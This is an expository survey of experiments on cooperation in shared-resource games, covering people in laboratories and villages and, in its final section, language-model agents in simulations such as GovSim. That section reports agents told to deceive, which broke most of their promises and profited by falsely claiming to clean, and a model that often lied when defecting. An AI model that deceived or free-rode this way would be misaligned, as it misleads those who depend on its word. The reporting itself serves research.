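One weakness of peer review was that students graded one another mainly on how many units they contributed and made little allowance for what those units cost. When unequal groups knew their costs in advance, review led high-cost students to contribute 10.5 units instead of 5.8. The extra units cost them a good deal and gained the group little, since the group gains seven times as much when a low-cost student contributes a unit. If fishers judged one another in the same way, a crew that could barely afford to stay in port would get no more credit than one that could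 easily afford it.

### Pledges that need everyone's approval

The economist Bård Harstad modelled a version of pledge and review in which countries all propose their own contributions to a public good at the same time, then decide whether to accept the whole set. If any country objects, they start again after a delay that reduces their payoffs. Lippert and Tremewan (2021) summarise his model and test a simpler version in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*.

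If one country slightly trims a generous pledge, the others could object, but the delay might harm them more than the trim, in which case they accept it. Since every country can reason this way, pledges shrink to what each would have done anyway.

Harstad's main result is that uncertainty can prevent this. If a country doesn't know how patient the others are, each cut to its pledge raises the risk that one of them would rather wait than accept, which gives it a reason to pledge more. Pledges are still smaller than under a traditional negotiated treaty, but Harstad argues that smaller pledges can persuade more countries to join.

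Lippert and Tremewan tested the idea in Auckland with 310 people, who played 20 rounds in pairs that changed every round. Each player had 12 points and could pledge any even number of them. If both players approved, the computer carried out the pledges, and a player who had pledged $x_i$ earned

$$12 - x_i + \tfrac{3}{4}\,(x_i + x_j).$$

If either objected, both got a fallback payment instead. In the simplest version this was 12 points, what each would earn if nobody contributed.

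A veto protects a player well against a complete free rider. If she pledges 12 and her partner pledges nothing, she would earn only 9 points if the pledges went ahead, so she objects and gets 12. The veto protects her less against a partner who contributes too little. If she pledges 12 and he pledges 6, she earns 13.5 points and he earns 19.5. She would lose 1.5 points by objecting, so she approves if she cares only about money. Selfish players can undercut each other this way until both pledge 2 or nothing.

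In two other versions, each player's fallback was equally likely to be 6 or 18 points. Both players learned the two fallbacks before pledging in one version, and only just before voting in the other. Theory predicts that when players learn the fallbacks only just before voting, both will pledge all 12 points, because a partner who draws 18 will accept nothing less.

| Version | Average pledge | Pairs that agreed | Average contribution |
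|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | no pledges | no vote | 2.6 |
| Vote, fallback of 12 | 7.6 | 70% | 5.5 |
| Vote, fallback of 6 or 18, known before pledging | 5.7 | 53% | 3.5 |
| Vote, fallback of 6 or 18, known only after pledging | 6.2 | 46% | 3.3 |

The last column counts a rejected pledge as a contribution of zero. Average earnings were about 10% higher in all three versions with a vote than without one. With a fallback of 12, the vote raised earnings from 22% to 46% of the possible gain over no cooperation. Uncertainty, which should have raised pledges to the maximum, did not help.

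Contributions did not decline over the 20 rounds when the fallback was 12, but fell sharply without a vote. Lippert and Tremewan suggest that the vote lets conditional cooperators test each new partner without risk. Even after meeting several free riders, they can keep making generous pledges, because a partner who pledges too little can't take advantage of them.

This explanation is plausible, but selfishness could produce much of the same behaviour. Given how people voted, a player with a fallback of 12 had the highest expected earnings if she pledged 8 points, 25% more than if she pledged nothing, which was her worst choice. So even a free rider had a reason to pledge generously if enough partners would reject a poor offer. About 6% of all votes were rejections that cost the voter money, and the risk of meeting such a partner may have deterred low pledges.

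A veto is also less effective when rejecting the pledges would leave people badly off. When both players knew that rejection would leave each of them with only 6 points, 91% of votes were in favour and contributions declined over time, much as they do without a vote. Fishers who expect their fish stock to collapse without an agreement may similarly accept a very unfair one. Kindness also weakened the veto when players learned their fallbacks only after pledging. Players who drew a fallback of 18 points while their partner drew 6 approved the pledges against their own interest in 19% of votes, which made it less risky to pledge little.

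Larger groups would find it harder to agree. If two independent voters both approve 70% of the time, each approves about 84% of the time. Five such voters would all approve in 41% of cases, and ten in 17%.

### "I will if at least three of us do"

Players can also state their conditions in advance. In 2018 Andreas Reischmann and Joerg Oechssler introduced the binary conditional contribution mechanism, in which each player offers to contribute if the total number of contributors reaches a certain level. Players submit their offers simultaneously, and a computer can then find the largest set of players whose conditions are all met and carry out their contributions. The other players contribute nothing.

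Suppose five players share a pool of 100 tokens with the same payoffs as the 60-token game. Each can take 20 tokens or none. If $c$ players take nothing, each of them earns $100c$ cents and each of the others earns $200 + 100c$. Everyone therefore earns 200 cents if nobody holds back and 500 if everybody does. The players make these offers:

| Player | Will take nothing if |
|---|---|
| Ana | at least 2 players do |
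| Ben | at least 3 players do |
| Carla | at least 3 players do |
| Dev | at least 4 players do |
| Eva | never |

Eva refuses to hold back, but the other four can, because Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev each accept a group of four. They earn 400 cents each and Eva earns 600. None of the four has to trust the others or guess what they will do. Anyone who requires at least two participants can't earn less than the 200 cents she would get if nobody held back, so the offer removes the fear of being exploited.

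Players still have an incentive to free ride. If Dev withdraws his offer, the conditions set by Ana, Ben and Carla are still met, so those three take nothing and Dev takes 20 tokens. His earnings rise from 400 to 500 cents while theirs fall to 300. Modest conditions make an agreement robust, but they also let people leave without ending it.

Ana, Ben and Carla could stop Dev from withdrawing by each requiring at least four participants. If he then withdrew, nobody would hold back and he would earn 200 cents instead of 400. Eva would still have no reason to join, because she would earn 600 cents outside the agreement and 500 inside it. The others could give her a reason by requiring all five, so that she would earn only 200 cents if she refused. But if she refused anyway, out of spite or because she had misunderstood the rules, all five would lose the benefit of the agreement.

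Some groups in Przepiorka and Diekmann's experiment with lasting damage could sign a contract that took effect only if everyone signed. If such a contract requires full restraint, a selfish student who expects no restraint without it should sign, because everyone earns more with it and it binds her only if the other four sign too. Students who kept the non-binding promises in the same game could be exploited by those who didn't.

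The contract would also have to be well designed. Restraint is no longer worthwhile near the end of that game, so the best contract would expire after period 7 or 8. Players bound by a contract would have to follow even its mistaken terms, whereas players who only make promises can adjust when circumstances change.

### Commitments without conditions

A binding commitment doesn't necessarily increase cooperation if it applies whatever the others do. In 2013 Gabriele Camera, Marco Casari and Maria Bigoni published an experiment in which strangers played an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation did not increase when players could send public messages that amounted to binding promises.

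This result is less surprising given that a free rider who believes another player's unconditional commitment to cooperate knows she can defect without losing that player's cooperation. In the 60-token pool, someone who binds herself to take nothing can no longer respond if the others take 20 tokens each. Getting players to believe one another may therefore not be enough to sustain cooperation.

She could limit this risk by committing a little at a time. Kurzban et al. (2001) studied small, irrevocable steps in a public-goods game played in real time. In the 60-token pool, a player might give up her right to one token, wait for the other two to do the same, and then give up another. If they don't follow, she loses 5 cents, whereas she could lose 100 cents by giving up all 20 tokens at once.

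Small steps suit conditional cooperators, who can stop as soon as the others do. A selfish player still has no reason to take the last step, because nobody can reward her for it afterwards. If everyone is selfish and everyone knows it, backward induction rules out the earlier steps too. A group with enough near-matchers could still complete most of the steps, and would find out early if it couldn't.

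### What somebody has to enforce

In every binding arrangement, a computer kept people from breaking their commitments. Outside the laboratory, somebody would have to enforce them. The next table applies each arrangement to the 60-token game. If everyone took 20 tokens, a player would earn 200 cents. The last column shows how far below that her earnings could fall if she held back.

| Arrangement | What somebody must enforce | Most that a careful player can lose |
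|---|---|---|
| Pledge with grades | Nothing | 100 cents |
| Pledges that need everyone's approval | The approved amounts | Nothing |
| Conditional offer | The offers whose conditions are met | Nothing |
| Contract that everyone must sign | The contract, once everyone has signed | Nothing |
| One-token steps | Each step after a player has taken it | 5 cents before she can stop |
| Unconditional commitment | The commitment, whatever others do | 100 cents |

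A "careful player" here rejects any set of pledges that would leave her worse off and asks for at least two participants in a conditional offer.

The Paris Agreement partly resembles both kinds of pledge and review. A country can look at the others' pledges and decline to join, as in Harstad's model. Once it has joined, nobody can make it carry out its pledge. Lippert and Tremewan suggest that the agreement's procedure may be useful, but their players knew that the computer would carry out every approved pledge. Barrett and Dannenberg's players had no such guarantee, so their results are probably a better guide to what happens after countries have joined. Governments can also make their climate pledges conditional on what other countries do, and surveys have gathered the public's views on this idea.

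### Users who stay outside

Conditional offers are harder to use with a resource that shrinks as people take from it, because outsiders can take more when the members of an agreement hold back. Suppose some of the eight players in the Indiana game, who have 25 tokens each, bind themselves to put only 4 each into the shared market, and the others put in whatever earns them the most. The table gives each player's earnings from the shared market beyond the wage, before the experimenters halve payments.

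| Players in the agreement | Tokens each outsider puts in | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | no members | 16 cents |
| 5 | 13 | 13 cents | 42 cents |
| 6 | 16 | 16 cents | 64 cents |
| 7 | 22 | 22 cents | 121 cents |
| 8 | no outsiders | 40 cents | no outsiders |

With five members, the agreement leaves them worse off than no agreement. With six, they only break even, and the two outsiders earn four times as much as before. But in the five-player pool, three participants were enough to make all three better off, because the outsiders there could not take more than they already did.

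A fisher who offers to hold back "if at least six of us do" would therefore gain nothing when exactly six agree, even if all six keep their word. She could ask for all eight instead, but then a single refusal would end the agreement. The last holdout would earn 121 cents if the other seven went ahead without him and 40 cents if he joined, so he has good reason to risk refusing in the hope that they will relax their condition.

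## Resource users in the field and the public in surveys

Most of the players so far were students who met for an hour or two. Economists have also run these games with people who make part of their living from a forest, a river or wild animals. Like students, these users often take less once they can talk, but the effect varies widely between groups and is sometimes absent.

### Forest users in Colombia

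The economist Juan Camilo Cardenas adapted the Indiana game for villagers in rural Colombia who gathered firewood, cut timber or hunted. Lopez and Villamayor-Tomas (2017), in *Understanding the Black Box of Communication in a Common-Pool Resource Field Experiment*, analysed 15 of his eight-person groups. In every round, each player chose to spend between zero and eight months in a shared forest. The group earned the most if everyone spent one month there, while selfish players would spend six.

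Players first sat back to back and played 7 to 10 rounds in silence. They then played 7 to 10 more, turning their chairs around to talk for five minutes before each one. A monitor announced only the group's total, so nobody could tell who had broken an agreement.

In the silent rounds, the average group spent 34.2 months in the forest, well below the selfish total of 48. When groups could talk, the average fell to 27.3 months, which closed only about a quarter of the remaining gap to the best total of 8. One group went from 28.1 months to 8.8, close to the best total. Thirteen of the 15 groups took less when they could talk, and the other two took slightly more. In five of the 13, the change could easily be due to chance.

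The analysis has no comparison group that kept playing in silence, so practice could explain part of the fall. Practice probably explains little of it, since students who played Janssen's grid game in silence emptied the resource faster as they gained experience.

### Which statements went with restraint

Lopez and Villamayor-Tomas sorted 1,493 recorded statements by topic and purpose, then estimated how the group's total changed with each kind. The table gives the estimated change for one additional statement.

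| What the speaker did | Change in the group's total (months) | Clear of chance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed a plan with numbers in it | −0.65 | Yes |
| Proposed a plan without numbers | +0.88 | No |
| Explained the conflict between private and group gain | −1.08 | Yes |
| Criticised the group or another player | −0.68 | Yes |
| Reported what the group had done, without criticism | +0.32 | No |
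| Described local life, purely as information | +1.13 | No |

Plans with numbers were associated with lower use, but general calls to take less were not. The messages in *Leading by Words* worked similarly, by giving everyone one amount to aim for. Lopez and Villamayor-Tomas had no separate category for players' promises about how much they themselves would take, so the table doesn't show how much personal announcements contributed.

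Criticism had the most consistent link with restraint, which Lopez and Villamayor-Tomas read as evidence that talk works by enforcing social norms. The link may partly run the other way, because a group that criticizes people often for breaking an agreement may have already agreed to hold back. As in the Indiana game, players may also have cut back because a bad round earned them little. The estimates also treat each round as a separate observation, although rounds played by the same eight people are not independent, so "clear of chance" probably overstates the evidence.

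### Paying for a meeting

In *Analyzing group communication dynamics and content in a common-pool resource experiment*, Hoffmann, Villamayor-Tomas and Lopez (2023) worked with 100 water users from the Coello watershed in Colombia, in groups of five. Unlike Cardenas's villagers, who could talk for free, these participants had to pay to communicate.

Each player had 20 tokens. A token spent on extracting water earned her 2 units but removed 3 units from a resource that the five players split equally, for a net gain of 1.4. A token spent on something else earned 1. Each token spent on extraction instead raised a player's own earnings by 0.4 units and lowered the group's total by 2, so spending all 20 on extraction was a dominant strategy, as full extraction is in the 60-token pool.

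After ten rounds without communication, players could buy a three-minute conversation before each of the next ten rounds. In half of the groups, all five players could talk if they paid a total of 100 units. In the other half, any player who paid 20 units could talk to the others who had paid.

A full meeting cost 100 units, which at 2 units a token a group recovered only if the meeting led it to take at least 50 fewer tokens over the remaining rounds. Groups whose members had to raise the 100 units together met 8 times out of a possible 100. They paid 2,267 units, although eight meetings cost 800, because the experimenters kept the money when a group paid too little or too much. Where each person paid separately, there were 17 meetings, none with all five members. On another 25 occasions, only one person paid and so had nobody to talk to.

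The next table regroups the results by whether a group ever met. The most that a group could take was 100 tokens a round.

| Groups | Number | Tokens taken per silent round | Tokens taken per round once talk was for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met at least once | 12 | 30.4 | 24.7 |
| Never met | 8 | 29.5 | 28.0 |

The groups that met reduced their use more, but people who can agree to pay for a meeting may be more willing to cooperate anyway. When the experimenters began letting groups pay to talk, they also cut the resource from 675 to 450 units, which could have made players more careful. Fifteen of the 20 groups took less in the first round after this change than in the round before, though only six of those 15 had met by then.

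Full meetings produced more specific plans and more criticism, the kinds of statement associated with restraint in Cardenas's groups. In smaller meetings, users talked more about local affairs and subjects unconnected to the game. These meetings also left out at least one user, and leaving people out had ruined agreements among the Indiana players.

### Hunters who report their catch

In an experiment in the Republic of Congo, free communication alone did not protect a shared resource. Marrocoli, Gatiso and colleagues (2018), in *Environmental Uncertainty and Self-monitoring in the Commons*, recruited 150 men with hunting experience in ten villages to play in groups of five for ten rounds. Each round represented a year, and each man divided its 12 months between farming, which paid 10 CFA francs a month, and hunting.

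A player hunted for a month by drawing a marble from a sack of 100. A red marble represented an animal and earned him 50 francs, while a black one earned nothing. The sack began with 80 red marbles. After each round the experimenters removed the animals killed and added new ones, reaching a maximum of ten a year when about 50 remained. At that level, the five men could hunt indefinitely if each hunted four months a year, since half of their 20 hunts would succeed and the ten animals killed would be replaced.

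The players split the value of any animals left at the end, so a kill cost the hunter 10 francs of his own share. Even so, hunting in the last year paid him more than farming as long as more than about 25 animals remained. Nobody learned how many animals the group had killed or how many were left, so each man had to judge from his own luck in hunting.

Ten groups played in silence, and ten could talk for two minutes between rounds. Another ten could talk and also place red and black counters on a public board to report their own hunts and kills. Nobody had to use the board, and the other players couldn't check whether a report was true.

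| Condition | Animals left at the end | Average earnings (CFA francs) |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 14.7 | 2,119 |
| Talk | 19.6 | 2,247 |
| Talk and public reports | 31.6 | 2,563 |

Talk with reports reduced time spent hunting, while talk alone had no detectable effect. The paper reports a 43% reduction, but its estimate of −0.43 is on a logarithmic scale, so the odds of choosing hunting over farming fell by about 35%. The stock still shrank to well below 50 animals. With ten groups in each condition, chance could explain the gap between 19.6 and 31.6 animals, although the evidence on hunting time is stronger.

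The conversations suggest one reason why talk alone failed. Players said things like "We need a strategy" and "We have to cooperate", but only hunters who had caught nothing told the others their catch. A man who wanted to match the others' restraint therefore didn't know how many animals they had taken. The board provided that information and pooled what the five men knew about how scarce the animals had become. Marrocoli and colleagues add that recording his own hunts may change how a hunter sees himself. Their experiment can't separate these explanations.

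Players reported their catches fairly honestly. They gave the correct figure 81.4% of the time, understated it 12% of the time and overstated it 6.6% of the time, and some of the wrong reports were probably unintentional. One player used the board to deceive the others. He hunted heavily, reported little and urged everyone else to cut back, and he earned the most of all 150 men. A few such players could make a real reporting scheme useless once the others found out.

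The hunting report recorded past behaviour rather than plans, but it was as easy to fake as a pledge. It seems to have helped because most people filled it in truthfully. However, making behaviour observable doesn't always increase restraint. In O'Garra and Alfredo's (2019) study of rural communities in India that share water treatment plants, its effect depended strongly on how people had behaved early on. If users start by taking a lot, a board shows conditional cooperators that there is no restraint to match.

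### Talk that left expectations unchanged

If people cooperate conditionally, an announcement should work by changing what they expect of one another. In *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024) measured those expectations among 216 villagers in northern Namibia. The villagers played one round of a public-goods game in groups of four. Each had 10 coins to keep or contribute, and the experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the group.

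One third of the villagers did not talk. Another third discussed farming with their group before they knew there would be a game, and the rest discussed the game. Everyone then guessed the average contribution of the other three and received a reward if the guess was correct.

| Conversation beforehand | Average contribution (of 10 coins) | Villagers who guessed the others' average correctly |
|---|---|---|
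| None | 3.31 | 33% |
| About farming | 4.14 | 38% |
| About the game | 5.46 | 56% |

The rise after talking about the game is clear. In a simple comparison, the smaller rise after talking about farming could be due to chance, though it became clearer when Hoenow and Pourviseh accounted for how many friends and relatives each person had in the group. The overall improvement is somewhat smaller than the one a written message produced in the single-decision test in *Leading by Words*.

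But the villagers' average guess of what their neighbours would contribute hardly differed between the three conditions. Those who hadn't discussed the game expected more than their neighbours gave, so discussion seems to have raised contributions closer to what people already expected. Better understanding doesn't explain the increase either. More people understood the game after discussing it, but in all three conditions those who understood it gave less than those who didn't.

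Hoenow and Pourviseh conclude that people felt bound by what they had said, whatever they expected from others. This matches the behaviour of Vanberg's students, who kept promises only to the person they had made them to. Conditional cooperation could still play a part, because the villagers reported only the average they expected, not how sure they were of it. Someone who expects 5 coins but fears getting none may give less, and a conversation could remove that fear without changing her best guess. The experiment also involved giving, so users of a forest or fishery might respond differently.

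Talk helped most in groups with few friends or relatives. Among villagers whose three partners were all friends or family, it had no detectable effect. Research in eight indigenous communities in India suggests something similar. In *Taking experiments to the field in indigenous communities* (2013), Ghate, Ghate and Ostrom had groups of five play a commons game for ten rounds, both in silence and with a discussion before each round. These communities had long traditions of shared norms, and Hoenow and Pourviseh cite the study to support the view that people who already trust one another don't need to talk to cooperate.

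### Neighbours after the game

People who live in the same village can reward or punish one another long after a game ends. Experimenters usually hide each person's choices and pay in private, but they can't stop players from telling each other afterward what they chose and earned. Cardenas's rules for the Colombian discussions forbade threats and promises of cash after the game, which would be needed only if players might otherwise have enforced their agreements.

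The stakes are small enough for relationships outside the game to matter. A Colombian water user gained 8 units a round by taking all 20 tokens instead of none, which was less than half of what it cost to join a conversation. She could lose more than that if neighbours who lend her tools or look after her children merely suspected her of cheating. The village may therefore later enforce a promise that appears to have no enforcement.

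This could bias the measured effect of talk in either direction. If neighbours punish broken promises after the game, the experiment overstates the effect of talk alone. It understates that effect if people already hold back without talking because they fear gossip. People with close ties show signs of this restraint. In Namibia, people who couldn't talk gave more when they had more friends and relatives in their group, and in Congo, men hunted less when they were related to the other players. But affection for family would have the same effect, and neither experiment separates it from fear of the consequences.

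Who is watching can also affect how players behave. During practice sessions, Marrocoli's team suspected that villagers were trying to please a white European researcher. To check, they asked 20 people in one village to divide money with an anonymous neighbour. People gave away 40% on average with the researcher in the room, compared with 8.9% when only local assistants were present. He stayed out of the hunting game after that. Few field experiments report such a test, and an effect of this size could easily be larger than the effect of letting players talk.

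Cárdenas and Ostrom (2004) found that people's past experience, their view of outside regulation and the make-up of the group influenced decisions in Colombian field games. This makes the games more realistic but also harder to generalise from, since people in two villages with the same payoffs may in effect be playing different games.

### Conditional cooperators and the state of a forest

Behaviour in a game matters for conservation only if it is related to behaviour in the field, and the evidence that it is related is mixed. Lopez and Villamayor-Tomas describe a Chilean study in which fishers from unions that managed their resource well cooperated more in a game than fishers from less successful unions. They also describe work with the Ache of Paraguay, who share food every day but did not show the same cooperation in the game.

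The best evidence of a link comes from Ethiopia. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, studied 49 groups that each managed a forest. They used a public-goods game to measure the share of conditional cooperators in each group, then compared this share with the condition of the group's forest and with survey answers about how much effort members put into monitoring it.

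Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had forests in better condition. They also did more monitoring, which took members' time and brought them no private reward. Rustagi and colleagues see monitoring as a key way conditional cooperators get others to cooperate.

Monitoring lets conditional cooperators see whether others are holding back, so they don't have to rely on what others say. It also lets the group catch and penalise people who take too much, so that one free rider doesn't gradually lead everyone else to overuse the resource. The Ethiopian forests are therefore evidence that conditional cooperators can protect a commons when they have patrols, but not that they could do so by announcing their intentions instead.

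The comparison also can't prove that conditional cooperators caused the forests to improve. People who use a healthy forest may see that restraint benefits them and become more cooperative. A third factor, such as distance from a timber market, could both protect the trees and make cooperation easier. To rule out such explanations, researchers would ideally assign people to forest groups at random, but they can't do that with real communities.

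Rustagi's *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management* uses methods that allow for pre-existing differences and for people not joining groups at random. Groups had the best forests when they had both formal rules on use and cooperative values, rather than just one of these. If that holds elsewhere, a fishing village may need both rules and conditional cooperators to manage its fishery well.

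### Support without proof of giving

A large American field experiment tested an even weaker signal than a pledge. Kessler (2017), in *Announcements of Support and Public Good Provision*, worked with a national charity that raises money in workplaces. The 278 workplaces in the experiment had more than 36,000 employees in total, and a randomly chosen 60% of the workplaces received a bag of pins that read "I Support", followed by the charity's name. Anybody could wear one, whether or not they had given or meant to give.

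Many organisers never handed out the pins, so Kessler used the random assignment to estimate the effect in workplaces that used them. Donations rose by \$865 per workplace, or 16% of the average, though the increase could plausibly be anywhere from about \$25 to \$1,700. The estimate also depends on knowing which workplaces used the pins, and a quarter of those that received them never answered the follow-up survey. Assuming that all of these used the pins lowers the estimate to \$598, or 11%.

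The increase came entirely from workplaces where 4% to 42% of employees had given the year before. There may have been too few supporters to wear the pins where almost nobody gave, and the pins conveyed little new information where many gave. This pattern fits the idea that a message changes behaviour mainly among people close to their threshold for cooperating.

Kessler then ran a laboratory experiment in which 468 students could give part of \$15 to a charity. Each student briefly stood at the front of the room with one other person. When pins were optional, students gave \$1.97 on average after seeing someone who wore one and \$1.17 after seeing someone who didn't. Students gave \$1.36 in versions where a pin couldn't signal support, so choosing not to wear an optional pin was also a signal. Only about a third chose to wear the pin, so the average donation with optional pins was \$1.45,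 just 9 cents more than when pins couldn't signal support.

In a later experiment, the anonymous statement "I support this charity" also increased donations. It had no additional effect when people could see how much the speaker had given, which suggests that they had used the statement to guess the amount. But it worked just as well when the speaker had no chance to give.

Charity is a favourable setting for unproven statements because an employee who donates in response to a colleague's empty gesture doesn't lose money to that colleague. In a fishery, by contrast, a fisher who stays in port because of a false promise leaves more fish for the person who made it.

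### Conditional pledges and foreign publics

Governments that pledge to cut emissions may hope to win over voters abroad, who can then press their own leaders to do more. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, tested this with three survey experiments in ten high-emitting countries. Unconditional pledges raised support for ambitious climate policy in other countries, but promises to act if others did had no such effect.

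People are willing to support more action when another country commits itself, which looks like conditional cooperation. Their indifference to conditional pledges is harder to reconcile with the games in which players could safely accept a conditional offer. The difference may be that a computer carried out those offers, whereas nobody can make a government act once others have met its conditions, so foreign voters learn little from a conditional pledge about what the country will do.

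Countries that asked for money or technology won foreign support for these transfers only if they combined a conditional pledge with an ambitious unconditional one. In most countries, people wanted part of their own country's pledge to be conditional only if the unconditional part was at least as large as the average cut needed to prevent dangerous warming. Aklin and colleagues conclude that conditional pledges do more to build support at home than to draw larger commitments from abroad.

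Survey answers don't necessarily lead to restraint, since people can support a policy without giving anything up and their governments may ignore them. Negotiators also know more than the public about how likely other countries are to keep their pledges, so they may take a conditional pledge more seriously than voters do.

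## AI agents as players in commons games

Researchers have also begun to run commons games with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in place of people. They call these players agents. Each agent receives a written prompt with the rules, a record of recent rounds and usually an objective, such as earning as many points as possible. The agent replies with some reasoning and a line that names its action, and a program reads that line and calculates the payoffs. If the agents can talk, the program also asks each one for a message and copies it into the others' prompts. One model can play every part, because each prompt contains only what that player is supposed to know.

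The order in which a program requests messages and actions determines whether a message is an announcement. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), both players write a message, and the program shows both messages before either player acts. Other programs request the action first, so the message is partly a comment on a choice already made.

### Five agents and a lake

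Much of this work builds on GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone caught and then talk freely. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A group succeeds if its fish last 12 months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

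Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, all released by mid-2024. Most used up the resource within about two months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of 15 runs. Without conversation, overuse by the four most successful models rose by 22% (21% in the paper's introduction). Overuse here means how often agents took more than the sustainable amount, not how many fish the groups lost. As in the Indiana experiments, agents could discuss past catches as well as plans in their conversations.

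The conversation may have helped mainly with the arithmetic. Models choosing a catch on their own picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time, whereas groups that talked usually agreed on a sustainable limit. In another test, the team added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating the largest catch that everyone could take without shrinking the stock. Groups then survived four months longer on average. By contrast, the people in Moir's experiment soon went back to overuse after hearing the best joint strategy. The comparison isn't exact, because GovSim's agents saw the sentence every month, but models seem to have more trouble than people in foreseeing the effects of overuse.

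The agents also rarely scolded one another. Excuses and rebukes made up only about 1% of what they said, and an agent that had caught a lot usually avoided the subject. The Indiana players, by contrast, complained loudly about broken agreements.

*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* largely replicated GovSim's main results and also tested newer reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

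Free riders are a problem in groups of AI agents too. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit, GPT-4o's groups succeeded in 5 of 15 runs instead of 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The damage was clearer in *Restitution Over Deterrence*, where one greedy outsider emptied a fishery within two or three rounds despite social pressure. Groups did 2.7 to 4.3 times better when a majority vote could return an offender's catch to the pool. Agents may be reluctant to use harsher measures. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents who wrote and voted on their own rules for a fishery readily drafted rules that would remove members to save the group, but almost never passed them.

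### One-word, public and private messages

Messages work about as well for language models in a stag hunt as they did for Charness's players in Barcelona. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play together. The models never cooperated without messages, but did so 96.7% of the time when each could send one word first.

The same two researchers also ran a ten-round public-goods game in which agents could fine one another.

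| Contributions multiplied by | Contribution rate, without and with messages | Average earnings, without and with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 48% and 71% | 184.4 and 127.5 |
| 4.0 | 55% and 100% | 457.9 and 480.0 |

With the lower multiplier, messages raised contributions but cut earnings by almost a third. Each extra contribution makes the group richer, so the fines must have taken away more than the extra contributions added. Students at Brown, by contrast, earned the most when they had both promises and fines. The perfect cooperation with the higher multiplier is less impressive because, if four players split the account equally, a multiplier of 4 gives each contributor her whole token back and removes the temptation to free ride.

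Cooperation also depends on who can read the messages. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of agents cooperated 59% of the time without messages, 92% with public messages and 70% with only private ones. Gemini agents cooperated less with private messages (31.5%) than with none (55.5%), which the paper attributes to side deals and unenforceable promises. The effect of public messages varied widely between models. Cooperation rose from 4.5% to 95% for Grok and from 55.5% to 99.5% for Gemini, and these two of the six models account for about two thirds of the overall rise. Qwen reached only 62% and often lied when it defected.

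Agents can cite their record in public messages. In a conflict game described in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet agents repeatedly cited the number of peaceful periods to date as a reason to remain peaceful. Communication reduced war overall, although some agents used it to justify attacking immediately.

### A deceiver among the cleaners

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) gave agents different characters to find out who benefits from messages when some agents lie. Every agent ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. The researchers told benevolent agents to care about the other player's payoff as much as their own and to avoid deception, but to defend themselves against exploitation. Deceptive agents were told that they cared more about their own payoff and might consider misleading others.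 Neutral agents simply pursued their own payoff.

In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, messages helped honest agents return to cooperation after defections. The program reversed one action in ten, so an agent couldn't be sure whether a defection was deliberate. After both players had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. In one game, two agents both kept defecting until one wrote "I hope we can both cooperate moving forward", and then both cooperated. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. Their partners stopped trusting them, and both sides ended up with low payoffs.

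In the second game, four players each chose every round whether to harvest apples or clean up waste. Harvesters split the apples equally and cleaners got none. Waste grew by 8 units a round, each cleaner removed 4, and the apple supply shrank once the waste passed 15. The group therefore needed two cleaners a round to keep the waste steady. The table shows average earnings per round when one agent differed from the other three.

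| Group | Messages | The one agent | Each of the other three | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deceptive, three benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| One deceptive, three benevolent | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |
| One deceptive, three neutral | No | 3.92 | 2.03 | 10.01 |
| One deceptive, three neutral | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 | 11.50 |
| One neutral, three benevolent | No | 4.03 | 1.72 | 9.19 |
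| One neutral, three benevolent | Yes | 1.50 | 2.39 | 8.67 |

When agents could send messages, a deceiver among benevolent agents earned nearly twice as much as it did in silence. Each of the others earned about a third less, but the group's total earnings rose. The deceiver's three groupmates cleaned in 62% to 63% of rounds in silence and in 71% to 78% with messages. This raised the average number of them cleaning per round from 1.9 to between 2.1 and 2.3, just enough to protect the resource by stopping waste from building up.

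Messages had the opposite effect on a neutral agent in a benevolent group. Without messages, it free-rode successfully and earned more than twice as much as the others, but with messages it earned the least. Neutral agents never pledged to clean in a round in which they harvested, whereas deceptive agents did so in 43% of their harvesting rounds. Messages seem to have curbed free riding by agents that didn't lie. They also slightly reduced this group's total earnings, because the agents cleaned more than necessary and left apples unpicked.

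Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the difference between the two games to whether an agent can withhold cooperation from one particular partner. In their prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose partner keeps defecting can defect too, which raises its own payoff from 0 to 1 and cuts the partner's from 5 to 1. In the cleaning game, the other agents cannot deny apples to the deceiver alone. If the other three take turns, so that two clean and one harvests in each round, the deceiver, who always harvests, still gets half of the apples, and each of the others gets a sixth. If they stop cleaning to punish it, they ruin their own harvest too.

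Two exact matchers in the 60-token pool face the same problem, because when one responds to a free rider, it also hurts the other. But the cleaning game also had more players, different payoffs and public instead of private messages. Researchers could test the explanation directly by letting the cleaners exclude a single agent from the harvest and leaving everything else unchanged.

These messages worked only partly as announcements. Each agent chose its action before it wrote its message, and the others read the message only at the start of the next round, although agents were told in the prompt that messages came before actions. Honest agents' messages did, however, help to predict what they would do next in the prisoner's dilemma.

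The deceiver's success is more surprising because its false claim to be cleaning reached the other agents at the same time as a record showing that it had harvested. A person would probably notice the contradiction after a few rounds, and a more capable model might too.

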